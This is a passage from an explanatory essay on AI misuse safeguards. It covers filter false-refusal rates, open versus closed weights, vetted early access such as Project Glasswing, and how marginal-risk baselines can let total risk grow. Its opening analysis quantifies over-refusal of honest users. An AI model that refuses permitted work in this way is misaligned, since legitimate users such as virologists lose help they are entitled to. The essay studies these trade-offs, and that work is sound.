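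Refusals and filters can affect far more honest users than misusers because there are so many more honest users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 in every million requests to a model seek help with serious harm, and that a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest. It would stop 95 misuses and about 5,000 harmless requests, more than 50 for each misuse. That is clearly worthwhile if the misuse is a biological attack, but it would not be for a filter that stopped rude poems. Makers should publish the rate of mistaken refusals next to the rate of correct ones, preferably for the groups most likely to be wrongly refused, such as virologists and security staff.

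The choice between hosted and open release affects every other safeguard. Anterola and colleagues represent this choice with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a programming interface, lower for restricted access and potentially higher for open weights. The multiplier makes options easy to compare, but its values are the researchers' own guesses, and they say their evidence is weakest here. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly concludes that it is unclear how well safeguards for open models will work and how much risk these models add compared with closed ones.

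Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They lowered this estimate to 0.4% if developers also kept their weights closed and protected their models against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. The experts judged these measures together, so we can't tell how much of the reduction would come from closed weights.

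### Giving defenders a head start

Staged release and vetted access can both give defenders time to prepare before misusers have the same abilities. With vetted access, a maker checks who people are and what they want the model for.

In April 2026, for example, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before comparable models spread. The case for such early access is strong in cybersecurity because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker later uses.

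How much withholding a model helps depends on whether defenders are faster than rival developers, so a long delay doesn't by itself prove that defenders gain a useful head start. Suppose defenders take an average of two years to deploy their repairs, while attackers take an average of three months to find a substitute for the withheld model. Under the assumptions of *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, defenders have about an 11% chance of finishing first within a one-year window. If the two averages were swapped, the chance would be 88%.

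In this case, a partial substitute appeared in the same month, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had broadly similar cyber abilities. OpenAI had its own safeguards, so GPT-5.5 would not necessarily have helped attackers to a similar degree. Outsiders can count the flaws that Anthropic's partners repaired, but they can't tell how many attacks this prevented.

Vetted access can also exclude people who maintain important software, which a count of repaired flaws doesn't measure. A large company with a security department is easy to check and likely to be invited. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used library may be hard to check and may not be invited, yet hospitals depend on software from both. A maker can reduce this problem by publishing its criteria, answering applications quickly and letting people appeal. It also has to be able to tell its users apart, which Anthropic could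 not do by nationality when it received the government's order in June 2026.

### Small additions and a growing total

A maker that estimates marginal risk has to choose a baseline, and people disagree about which one to use. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argued for judging open models by what they add to existing technology, after allowing for existing defences and new ones that people could build. For example, a phishing filter works whether a person or a model wrote the email. By January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that people should evaluate the risks of openness this way.

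This approach keeps makers from restricting a component because of harm it doesn't cause. In the invented example, when a good free substitute exists, fraudsters take $1.12 million a year even if the voice-cloning team publishes nothing. Refusing to publish would save victims about a tenth of that amount and deprive every honest user of the component. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, but finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

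The objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten teams release voice cloners one after another, and each raises fraudsters' chance of success by a tenth of its previous level. With the invented numbers from before, no release adds more than $95,000 a year through existing attempts, so all ten would pass a limit of $100,000. Together, though, they raise the chance of success from 1% to 2.6%, and victims lose about $640,000 a year more than at the start. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger for language models. If developers compare each model with the riskiest ones already available, each can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

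*Marginal risk is BS*, a blog post, adds that a developer can stay within any limit on single steps by taking smaller steps more often, without slowing down overall. The post compares AI developers to a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses carelessly, and argues that the existence of another careless laboratory would not be an excuse. This moral objection to taking part in a wrong that others would commit anyway is stronger against companies that build the most dangerous models than against someone who publishes one more ordinary voice cloner.

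Competition can lead companies to accept more risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models when judging their own risk. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, said they might lower their safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can judge a rival's abilities and safeguards accurately enough to do this. The total risk can also rise if more people use weakly protected models, or if misusers combine models with different strengths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

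A maker needs to know the marginal risk to judge what its own restraint would achieve, but a government or an industry can't use that figure to judge whether the total risk is tolerable. A maker could easily report two figures, one compared with the best tools available today and the other with those available on a fixed date, such as the end of 2022. The second figure would not fall merely because other people had released something dangerous since then.

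Restraint by one maker may also be the wrong remedy when the total is too high. If the voice-cloning team publishes its component when a good substitute exists, fraudsters make 10,300 attempts a year and succeed in 3% of them. If banks then start calling customers back before large transfers, and the success rate falls to 1%, this would prevent $824,000 of harm a year. That is nearly eight times as much as withholding the component would prevent, because the banks' precaution works against every cloner.
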